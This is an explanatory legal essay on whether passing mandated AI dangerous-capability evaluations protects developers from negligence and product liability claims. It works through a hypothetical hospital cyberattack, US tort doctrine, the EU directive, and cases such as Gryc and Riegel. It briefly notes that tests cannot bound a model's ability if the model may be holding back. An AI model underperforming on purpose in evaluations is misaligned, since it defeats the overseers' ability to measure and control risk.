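# Mandated AI evaluations as liability shields and compliance defenses

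## What an AI evaluation is and how it could matter in a lawsuit

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model to learn what it can do or how it behaves. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which some statutes call frontier developers, run these tests before release, and governments have begun to require them or give them legal weight. If a model passes a test and later contributes to someone's injury, the pass could give the developer anything from no protection to complete protection from lawsuits, depending on the law that applies and, in many cases, on how well the developer tested.

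### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For liability, the most important ones test whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It distinguishes capability evaluations from other kinds of test. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Safeguard testing, or red-teaming, checks the protections a developer puts around a model. Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with other tools, such as an internet search. A good result on one kind of test does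 not establish a good result on another.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, a document that reports their tests and safeguards, shows how a developer uses test results to classify a model's risk. One test has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and a model earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. A sample of 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and the strongest GPT-5.6 model scored 55.5%. On another test, with 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the same model scored 43.5% against a threshold of 54%. Results on three of four such tests exceeded the thresholds, so OpenAI treated the models as having "High" biological capability, a level that brings extra safeguards. It ran three tests for the next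 level, "Critical", found no result above the threshold and concluded that the models did not need to be treated as Critical.

A developer would want to show a court that its model passed an evaluation. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a model passes by doing badly at the tasks. The line between pass and fail is a matter of judgment, since people choose the questions, the experts the model is compared with, and the number of tests that count. No settled method constrains those choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge and offered NIST's own for voluntary adoption.

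### Elicitation, and what a pass establishes

A score depends on how much work the testers put into elicitation, which means getting a good performance out of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, many attempts from which the tester keeps the best, and several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers. Testers can also place the model inside a scaffold or harness, software that gives it tools and repeatedly sends it back to the task. Citing earlier research, the institute says the gain from elicitation is comparable to that from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison in which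 one model's pass rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

Under-elicitation means testing with too little of this effort, so that the result understates what the model can do in use. It need not be deliberate. Testers may run the model at a low reasoning setting to save money, or allow it only one attempt. They may also leave its safeguards on and count each refusal as an inability. To avoid this error, OpenAI counted refusals as successes on the biological tests in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can also inflate the score by tuning their prompts on the same questions they later report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises them to hold back a separate set of questions for the final run and to record every setting they tried and dropped.

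A test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot. If the model completes a task, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it did not succeed with those prompts, those tools and that budget. OpenAI concedes this in both system cards, which describe evaluations as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do, because further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that tests of behaviour give no upper bound on ability unless the testers may assume that the model is not holding back. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

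A pass therefore means that the model did not show the capability under the test conditions, not that it lacks the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation method is a claim about a testing configuration. Developers sometimes word their findings with this in mind. In a notice of 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By the September system card, it had placed the model at that level.

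A pass can still be good evidence that a model poses little risk if the testers used better tools and more computing power than any likely criminal could, but it is weak evidence if they only typed in a few plain questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities. They also doubt that developers can yet justify many of these assumptions, which is a reason for caution about basing legal protection on the results.

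### The hospital case

Suppose a statute requires developers to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A developer runs the required test, the model passes, and the developer releases it. Months later, a criminal gives the model better tools than the testers did and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's systems go down, treatment stops, and patients suffer physical injuries. The patients sue the developer, which cites the test result in its defense.

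van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a similar example, in which a company releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing American law. The developer in the hospital case did evaluate its model, and the dispute is over what that earns it.

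The developer might invoke the same pass in two settings. One is the patients' suit for damages, where the usual issue is whether the developer took reasonable care. The other is an action by a regulator, which can seek a fine or a restriction even if no one has been harmed, and where the usual issue is whether the developer complied with the statute. In the European Union, as Riegler and colleagues explain, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to evaluate such a model itself and, if necessary, to restrict its availability. A pass could defeat a regulator's complaint that the developer never ran the required test without defeating the patients' claim, because a developer can meet every requirement in a statute and still be careless in a way the statute doesn't cover.

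### What the patients would have to prove

The patients' most likely claim is negligence. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue.) The claim has four elements, which VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts*, a university textbook chapter, lays out much as any court would:

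- **Duty.** The developer owed the patients reasonable care. In general everyone owes this to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm.
- **Breach.** The developer fell short of the standard of care, meaning the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable firm in its position.
- **Causation.** The breach brought about the injury. The standard instruction to California juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), asks whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.
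- **Harm.** The patients suffered an injury that the law recognises. Physical injury qualifies, whereas negligence law protects against purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. Patients whose records leaked but whose treatment went on would have a harder case.

The passing result matters most to whether the developer breached its duty of care. The developer would argue that it acted reasonably by running the legally required test and relying on the result. The patients would reply that a reasonable firm knows such results are lower bounds on what a model can do, and tests with the tools available to criminals. If the jury agreed, the patients would still have to link the poor test to the attack by showing that a better one would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have held the model back or added safeguards that worked.

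The developer could also argue that the criminal's attack was an intervening cause, which breaks the chain of liability. Courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse this way if the defendant could not have foreseen it, so the developer could say that passing the evaluation made this attack unforeseeable. That argument looks weak, because a legislature that requires a test for help with cyberattacks has plainly foreseen them, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that many experts and developers have themselves warned of serious misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and American states have disagreed on the comparable question of whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

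The developer's other argument is that the criminal's tools did the damage and the model contributed little. Experiments by Riegler and colleagues would support this argument. They built a bug-hunting system around a very small model, and the system found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. Without the hand-made components, the model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program, though it identified the right line of code for two. A much stronger model would presumably contribute far more, so the patients would need expert evidence about the particular model and harness.

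The patients might also claim that the model was a defective product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, they would not need to prove negligence. They would generally need to show only that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. One test of defectiveness is whether the product is as safe as consumers may legitimately expect. For this claim, the passing evaluation result matters as evidence about the model's condition when it was sold. The developer's diligence in testing matters less, though some branches of product liability come close to negligence in practice. The patients would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

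### Who required the test, and who ran it

The developer in the hospital case ran a mandated evaluation, one that a law requires. Other evaluations are voluntary, and a voluntary evaluation is recognised if a law attaches some benefit to it. A developer that skips a mandated evaluation risks penalties and gives injured people an argument in court, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A developer that skips a recognised evaluation only loses the benefit. Much government testing began as voluntary. In an early account of its methods, the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that its testing relied on an agreement with leading companies and that it selected models by estimated risk because it lacked the capacity to test every release.

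Who ran the test is a separate question. A developer has the fullest access to its own model but also a commercial interest in a pass. An outside tester is more independent but often has less money, and the International Network's guide doesn't settle whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A regulator may run a test itself or review someone else's. Either adds an official judgment that the work was adequate, if the regulator examined the elicitation as well as the score. In the hospital case, the law required the test, but the interested party produced the result.

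### The ladder of legal effects

A legislature or court could give the pass any of five degrees of effect, from weakest to strongest.

| Legal effect | What happens to the pass | What the patients would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible | The jury never hears of it. | Duty, breach, causation and harm, with no test result to answer. |
| Evidence | The jury weighs it with everything else. | The same four elements, including that the developer was careless despite the pass. |
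| Rebuttable presumption | The court must conclude that the developer took reasonable care unless the patients bring enough evidence against it. | The four elements, with evidence of carelessness strong enough to overturn the presumption. |
| Affirmative defense or safe harbor | The developer wins if it establishes that it met the stated conditions, even if it was negligent. | The four elements, and enough to defeat the developer's showing that it met the conditions. |
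| Preemption or immunity | The law bars the claim. | That their claim falls outside the bar; proof of carelessness alone would not help. |

Patients who sue for negligence must already prove breach, so a presumption of due care changes little unless the law also requires unusually strong evidence, or a particular kind of evidence, to rebut it.

An affirmative defense puts the burden of proof on the developer. For example, California's jury instruction on a plaintiff's own carelessness, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), requires the defendant to prove both that the plaintiff was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Proving this only reduces the damages, whereas a full affirmative defense ends the claim. A safe harbor is a statutory provision under which those who meet stated conditions are not liable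 for stated harms. The strongest protections are preemption, where federal law displaces state law, including state damages claims, and immunity, where a legislature bars the suit.

How much under-elicitation matters depends on the legal effect of a pass. If the pass is evidence or raises a presumption, the patients can attack it by showing that the testers used poor tools. Under a safe harbor, that attack works only if the conditions include the quality of the testing. A statute that required only a completed test and a score below the threshold would protect the developer in the hospital case, however weak the test was. Under preemption or immunity, the court may never consider the quality of the test.

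Unless a legislature has provided otherwise, American courts do not treat regulatory compliance as a complete defense. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and they advise legislatures to proceed carefully before making it sufficient.

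## The ordinary rule: compliance is evidence of care, not proof of it

In American courts, a defendant that breaks a safety statute has usually been negligent for that reason alone, but obeying the statute is only evidence of reasonable care, which the jury may accept or reject. The developer in the hospital case could therefore lose on the question of breach because it skipped the required evaluation, but passing the evaluation would not guarantee a win on that question.

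### Breaking a safety statute and keeping one

Lawyers call the rule for violations negligence per se. Its standard wording comes from the Restatements, summaries of American law that courts can choose to adopt. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes them. Under § 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), anyone who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that followed and to protect people like the victim. A large majority of states follow the rule. One excuse is that the defendant used reasonable care in trying to comply.

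If the developer had skipped the test, the patients would argue that a law requiring developers to test whether their models help with cyberattacks exists to prevent attacks like this one and to protect people who depend on the targeted computers. If the court agreed, the patients would have established breach without having to show what a reasonable firm would do. They would still have to prove causation, and the developer could reply that its model would have passed anyway, so skipping the test made no difference. The weaker the required test, the more convincing that reply would be.

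The classic statement of the rule is § 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), under which complying with a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence where a reasonable person would take additional precautions. Under the accompanying comment, such laws normally set a minimum, but a jury, or even a judge, may accept that minimum as sufficient when nothing about the situation called for more. Section 16 of the newer Restatement keeps the rule and describes compliance as evidence that the defendant was not negligent. Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) likewise write in *Product Liability and Safety*, a guide for lawyers, that a jury can typically consider compliance but may still find negligence if reasonable conduct called for further precautions.

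Section 16 does contain one firm protection. A court cannot find a defendant negligent for omitting a precaution that would have broken a statute. This would help a developer if the patients complained that it should have read its customers' private messages for signs of an attack, but a privacy law forbade that. The protection does not help a developer accused of testing badly, unless a law prohibits testing more rigorously than the minimum.

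### When compliance deserves more weight

The American Law Institute addressed products separately in 1998, in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under § 4, a design that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. A court may consider compliance when deciding whether a design is defective, but compliance does not settle the question. Critics of the tort system had wanted compliance to carry more weight. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article on the new text, the drafters declined and largely followed existing court practice, a policy the article calls generally wise.

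Under the comments to § 4, compliance should count heavily when the standard is recent and addresses the specific design or warning issue before the court. The court should also be confident that the process behind the standard was full, fair and thorough and drew on real expertise. When these conditions are met, a judge may occasionally rule as a matter of law that a complying product is not defective, which takes the question away from the jury. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the agency based its standard on false information or if someone withheld information the agency needed.

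A mandated AI evaluation could do well or badly on each of these points. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks addresses the risk in the hospital case, but a biology test would be irrelevant. Recency is harder to satisfy because scores depend heavily on the harness. If criminals acquire better tools, a test can go out of date even though its questions haven't changed.

The quality of the process for setting the test probably matters most. If a regulator studied the question and then fixed the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark, a court would have an expert judgment to respect. The court would have little to defer to if the statute left all of this to the developer, because no official would have decided that the test was adequate. A developer that ran a stronger test internally, saw the model succeed and showed the regulator only the weaker result would be in the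 worst position.

### Why courts treat standards as a floor

Schwartz (1988), in *The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions*, defended the traditional rule against many reform proposals. Courts had long regarded statutory and regulatory standards as good measures of the minimum care tort law requires, but not of the maximum. She argued that modern regulation made this view more compelling, at least in some respects. Businesses control much of the information regulators need and have greater resources to press their case. Standards become obsolete, and agencies lose funding or fail to act when an administration hostile to regulation takes office. If compliance decided lawsuits, tort law would have the same weaknesses.

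The proposals Schwartz opposed varied in strength. The most radical would have made courts defer completely to agencies that comprehensively regulate a product. Most would have created only a rebuttable presumption of adequate care, and they differed over what would rebut it. One required clear and convincing evidence that the standard was inadequate, and another required proof that the standard was clearly out of date or rested on inaccurate information from the regulated parties. Kansas had enacted a milder version, under which the plaintiff had to prove that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. That rule would add little to what people suing for negligence must already prove, but, as Schwartz pointed out, people claiming that a product was defective would also have to prove carelessness.

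Supporters of the reforms replied that juries are badly placed to second-guess experts. Schwartz quotes two of them. Henderson thought agencies had a "tremendous advantage" in deciding how much design safety is enough, a question whose parts all depend on one another. Huber argued that agencies can compare the risks of many products, whereas a court sees one product and one injured person, and tends to make things worse when it overrides the agency's choice. Keeton argued more narrowly that courts could treat general safety rules as minimums but should defer more when an agency has examined and approved the specific product in the lawsuit.

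Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, argues on economic grounds that if an agency has balanced benefits against costs, a court that demands more upsets the balance. Where ordinary standard-setting regulation exists, she would have negligence law adopt the agency's standard as the full measure of due care, and use lawsuits to punish those who fall below it. But she thinks tort law handles very unlikely events better, since writing and enforcing a rule for each is expensive, and that regulation works better when the companies responsible could not afford to pay for the harm. A rare but enormous AI-assisted attack fits both descriptions, so her criteria do not clearly favour either system.

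Logue (2010) argues in *Coordinating Sanctions in Torts* that tort liability should give way entirely only if a regulatory standard is both an efficient floor and an efficient ceiling and the agency fully enforces it. By an efficient ceiling he means, roughly, a level beyond which further precautions would cost more than the accidents they prevent. If the standard is only a floor, or enforcement is incomplete, tort liability should still have a role.

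A requirement merely to run an evaluation fails Logue's test because it doesn't specify how much testing is enough, let alone how much is too much. The argument from expertise is persuasive only where an expert body has answered the question the jury would otherwise decide. In the hospital case, that question is whether the developer should have tested with better tools before release. A regulator that prescribed the tools after weighing the alternatives would have answered it, but a legislature that merely told developers to test would not have.

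### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

The developer might also defend its test by showing that every other developer tests the same way. Courts treat this evidence much as they treat compliance. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision of the federal appeals court in New York.

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner could point out that only one line supplied its tugs with sets. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a reliable set cost little and masters who had heard the forecasts would have taken shelter. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged"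 in adopting new devices and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Critics of the rule include Epstein, who argued, according to Logue, that courts should generally defer to custom in deciding whether a defendant was negligent. Logue rejects that conclusion. Deference makes most sense where the people at risk are also customers, who can pay for more safety or go elsewhere. The hospital's patients had no dealings with the developer and no influence over how it tested, so a custom among developers is weak evidence of the care the patients were owed.

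*The T.J. Hooper* also shows that a defendant's ignorance can itself result from carelessness. The masters had no radios, so they did not know that a storm was coming. Given the pass, the developer in the hospital case may have had no reason to expect the attack, but that does not answer the complaint that a reasonable firm would have used the equipment that revealed the danger.

A pass therefore does different work on foreseeability and on breach:

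- **Foreseeability.** The pass tends to show that the developer had no specific warning about this model, though not that such attacks were unforeseeable in general.
- **Breach.** The pass shows that the developer did what the statute told it to do, and some juries will find that enough. Its weight depends on whether the test resembled one that a careful firm would have run, given the tools that criminals were likely to have and the cost of doing better.

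A developer that tested well and still missed the danger has a good defense, both that it was unaware of the danger and that it wasn't careless. If a developer ran a weak test, passing it may help show that the developer was unaware of the danger, but that won't excuse the developer if better testing equipment was cheap and available.

### A product that passed an invalid test: *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson*

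In December 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached over an electric stove to turn off a timer, and her pajamas caught fire. The burns covered 20% of her body and left permanent scars. The pajamas were made from untreated cotton flannelette produced by Riegel Textile Corporation, and the cloth had passed the test that federal law required for clothing fabrics. A jury awarded her $750,000 in compensation and $1,000,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both awards in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (Justice Todd, 1980).

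In the test, a technician dried a strip of cloth two inches by six, mounted it at a 45-degree angle and held a small flame to it for one second. A napped fabric such as flannelette passed if it did not catch fire in that second, or if it did but took more than four seconds to burn along five inches. Riegel's cloth passed because it did not ignite in one second. When technicians held the flame there until it did, the cloth took an average of 9.8 seconds to burn the five inches, more than twice the four-second threshold.

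The plaintiffs' expert then ran a test that was closer to the accident. He dressed a child-sized mannequin in a copy of the pajamas and touched the hem to a heat source like the family's stove. The cloth ignited at once, and the front of the top burned from hem to neck in four to five seconds. Pajamas made of newsprint burned only slightly faster, and ordinary newspaper passed the federal test with a margin of 48%.

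What Riegel knew was decisive for the punitive award. Its head of research had learned that newspaper and 19 other samples of paper passed the test, and had told a senior official. In a 1956 memorandum headed "Flammability Liability", another official wrote that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg". Riegel faced about six lawsuits over flannelette fires between 1960 and 1967. In April 1968, after the cloth in Lee Ann's pajamas had left the factory, the company wrote in a letter that trials of flame-retardant flannelette had been satisfactory, but that because of the cost it would not use the treatments until federal law required it. There was also evidence that the textile industry had devised the test and influenced the government to adopt it.

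Riegel argued that it was entitled to rely on the statute. The trial judge called this argument specious, given what the company knew. The Supreme Court agreed that compliance did not rule out punitive damages, though it might be relevant to them, and rejected Riegel's claim that the federal statute preempted the award. Riegel had stronger evidence on other points, but the jury believed the plaintiffs. Riegel's experts testified that no durable treatment then available would have left the cloth soft, strong and affordable, and even the plaintiffs' witnesses admitted that no mill was selling treated flannelette in any volume in 1967.

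A plaintiff will not always get the same result when a product passes a poor test. In *Brech v. J.C. Penney Company, Inc*, a federal appeals court considered the claim of a woman whose flannelette nightgown had caught fire while she was cooking. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, had found for the seller after evidence that the fabric exceeded the federal standard four times over. The punitive award in *Gryc* would also be harder to win today. Because Riegel had not objected to the instruction at trial, the jury had to find only willful or reckless disregard on the ordinary balance of the evidence. Minnesota Statutes' *549.20 Punitive damages* (2005) requires clear and convincing evidence of deliberate disregard for the rights or safety of others.

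*Gryc* suggests what evidence the patients in the hospital case should look for. A general admission that test results are lower bounds, such as OpenAI makes in its system cards, would show that the developer understood the limits of testing, but not that it knew this particular test was worthless. An internal record of the same model completing an attack with a better harness would come much closer to showing that. So would a record that the developer had run the required test on an older model that criminals were already using for such attacks, and that it had passed. Like the newspaper in *Gryc*, that result would have shown the developer that the test could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

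Given evidence of this kind, the developer could no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had seen either the danger or that its test could not detect it. In deciding breach, the jury would consider that the developer relied on a passing result it had reason to disbelieve. The developer would look even worse if it had lobbied for the weak test.

### When the jury never hears of compliance: *Sullivan v. Werner*

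In Pennsylvania, a developer facing a product liability claim might not be able to mention its compliance to the jury. Michael Sullivan sued after the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed and he fell through. He claimed that the design was defective because a user could accidentally turn the pins holding the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's, wanted to show that the scaffold met federal workplace safety regulations and the standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body. The trial judge excluded that evidence. When the jurors asked to inspect a scaffold, defense counsel first covered its certification stickers. The jurors also asked whether the federal workplace regulator inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the regulator at all. They awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

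Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* in December 2023. In the lead opinion, Justice Mundy (2023) reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. Pennsylvania follows an older Restatement rule that makes a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller took "all possible care". On this view, proof that an agency or industry body would approve the product does not establish any of its characteristics, and it encourages the jury to ask whether the manufacturer behaved well.

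Justice Mundy's lead opinion was not a majority opinion, because one seat was vacant and only Dougherty and Wecht, of the six justices who took part, joined it. Justice Donohue's concurring opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) supplied the fourth vote for the result. She agreed that evidence of a manufacturer merely following its industry is irrelevant in such a case, but she left open whether a standard might prove something more. She objected that the defendants had not put the standards into the record. She used a lawsuit about ladders to describe how such standards can come about. Ladder manufacturers and suppliers funded the standards through a trade institute, a committee of manufacturers, users and others wrote them, and each manufacturer then tested its own products on what amounted to an honor system. A standard of that sort might do no more than make existing industry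 practice official.

Chief Justice Todd, joined by Justice Brobson, dissented in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) and would have admitted the compliance evidence. (She is not the judge who wrote *Gryc*.) She reasoned that a design that meets a standard can help show which safety features are feasible and what they cost, both of which the jury must weigh. She found it unfair that Pennsylvania lets plaintiffs prove that a product violated a standard but bars defendants from proving that theirs complied. Citing an industry group's count, she noted that 44 states admit evidence of compliance with mandatory government standards, 46 admit it for voluntary industry standards, and only Montana shares the lead opinion's position.

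Because only three of six justices endorsed the rule, it may not bind later courts. The law firm Spilman and Bexis (2024), a legal blogger who had handled the defense side of the appeal, both make this point. Trial judges still have reasons to follow the rule, because the court's 1987 decision excluding industry standards and the intermediate appeals court's published ruling against Werner both remain in place.

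The rule also applies only to strict-liability design claims in which the plaintiff argues that a product's risks outweighed the cost of making it safer. It does not govern negligence claims, where the jury must judge the maker's conduct. And a manufacturer can still win when compliance evidence is excluded. In *McDonnell v. MTD Products, Inc* (Bowes, 2026), a lawnmower injury case, the trial judge excluded evidence of compliance with industry standards and government regulations. The manufacturer's expert instead re-created the accident on a tilted platform to show that the injury could have happened even with the safer design the plaintiffs proposed. The jury found no defect after about two hours, and the appeals court affirmed in August 2026.

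The lead opinion in *Sullivan* contains a qualification that could matter a great deal for AI. It excludes the conclusion that a product complied with a standard, but presumably not evidence of the features that made it comply. With a scaffold, these are easy to separate, since a jury can examine a pin without hearing about any standard. But an evaluation score is both the basis for saying that the developer met the statute and a measurement of what the model did under certain conditions.

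If the hospital's patients brought a strict-liability claim in Pennsylvania, the developer could therefore try to introduce the test as evidence without mentioning that the law required it or that the model passed. The patients could then challenge the test by showing what it didn't cover. That might be fairer than having the jury rely mainly on the word "passed". No Pennsylvania court appears to have considered the question for AI, and a judge might still decide that arguing about the test would distract the jury from the model.

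### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union will soon apply a rule under which compliance protects companies even less, though for different reasons. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, settling the question that American courts have left open, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

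An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant safety requirements, so compliance with those requirements is one consideration among several.

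As in American law, a violation counts for more than compliance. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Compliance creates no presumption that the product was free of defects. If the developer had skipped a required cyberattack test, the patients could try to invoke this rule, but they would first have to persuade the court that a duty to test is a product safety requirement. The developer could reply that the duty governs its conduct, and that nothing in the model itself broke the law. Courts have not yet decided this question.

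The directive includes a very limited compliance defense, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect itself resulted from obeying legal requirements. For example, a developer could raise this defense if a law obliged it to give every user access to the function that made the attack possible. The defense would fail in the hospital case because the law required only a test, not the release of a model that could help attack a hospital. The defense resembles the protection in § 16 of the American Restatement for a defendant that could have taken a precaution only by breaking the law.

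The pass is more relevant to another defense, under which a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict or remove this defense in some circumstances. The developer would offer the pass as proof that the danger was undiscoverable, but the standard is what existing knowledge allowed anyone to discover, not what this developer found. If published elicitation methods would have exposed the capability, the defense fails even if the developer acted in good faith. It could succeed if a thorough test using the best methods then known had also found nothing.

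Two other provisions would help the patients. A manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party's act contributes to the damage alongside the defect, so the developer could not reduce what it owed by blaming the criminal. Once claimants have presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the developer refused to hand over its test records for the model, the court would presume that the model was defective.

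## When federal approval displaces damages claims: drugs and medical devices

Congress can make compliance a stronger defense than evidence of care through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so preemption can end an injured person's lawsuit before a jury hears how careful the company was. The Supreme Court developed its rules on when federal approval has this effect mainly in cases about drugs and medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale. In June 2026, the Court applied the rule for devices to pesticide labels in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

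### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause doesn't mention lawsuits, and courts long disagreed about whether it covered them. The argument for covering them is that a jury that awards damages because a catheter was too weak has in effect ordered the manufacturer to build a stronger one.

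Preemption is implied when a federal statute has no clause that settles the matter and a court infers that federal law displaces state law. A court may infer this because a company cannot obey both laws at once, which is called impossibility, or because the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. The federal statute on prescription drugs has no express clause covering damages claims, so drug manufacturers have had to argue implied preemption, and they have had most success with impossibility.

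### Clearing a device and approving one

Until 1976, the federal government left the review of new medical devices largely to the states. Congress changed this after reports of serious infections and several deaths among users of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The new statute sorted devices by risk and normally required premarket approval for the riskiest group, Class III, which includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. To get approval, the manufacturer submits detailed evidence, and the FDA must find a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

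Congress made an exception for devices already on the market, which could stay there until the FDA reviewed them. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also allowed new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. Lawyers call this second route clearance, or the 510(k) process. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each approval and 20 on each clearance. The FDA could not keep up with the longer process, and clearance became the usual route to market. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since the statute had taken that route.

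One of the cleared devices was a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic notified the FDA in October 1982 that it planned to sell the lead, and the next month the agency found it equivalent to older products. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed on 30 December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

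Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding, together with the agency's continuing power over the product, amounted to a federal requirement to keep the design as it was. The justices rejected this argument. The FDA clears a new device by comparing it with an old one, so the new device can qualify even if it is as dangerous as the old one. The FDA had also warned Medtronic by letter that the finding did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that advertising it as approval would break the law. The agency had not required the lead to take any particular form, so Lohr's negligent design claim imposed nothing different from a federal requirement.

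Her manufacturing and warning claims also survived, by five votes to four, because the FDA's rules on those subjects applied to devices in general rather than to pacemaker leads specifically. The Court added that a state may always award damages for breaking a duty that matches a federal one. Such claims, known as parallel claims, remain the main way around preemption.

Twelve years later, a case about a different Medtronic product had the opposite result. It began in 1996, when a surgeon tried to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery with a balloon catheter. The label advised against using it in arteries as diseased and calcified as his, and gave a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The surgeon inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law.

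The FDA had given this catheter full premarket approval in 1994 and approved changes to its label in 1995 and 1996. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held that the approval barred the claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* reports an 8-to-1 vote and lists negligent testing among the claims that an approval can preempt. Justice Scalia reasoned that premarket approval is a federal safety review, whereas clearance is an exemption from that review. Once the FDA has approved a device, the manufacturer must build it almost exactly as described in its application and needs permission for any change that affects safety. A jury that demanded a safer catheter would therefore, in effect, be adding a requirement to the FDA's.

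Like Huber, Scalia doubted that juries could make such decisions well, because the patients a device has saved are not in court. The FDA, by contrast, weighs benefits against risks, and it once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take away all judicial recourse without saying so. Scalia replied that the clause's own terms took it away.

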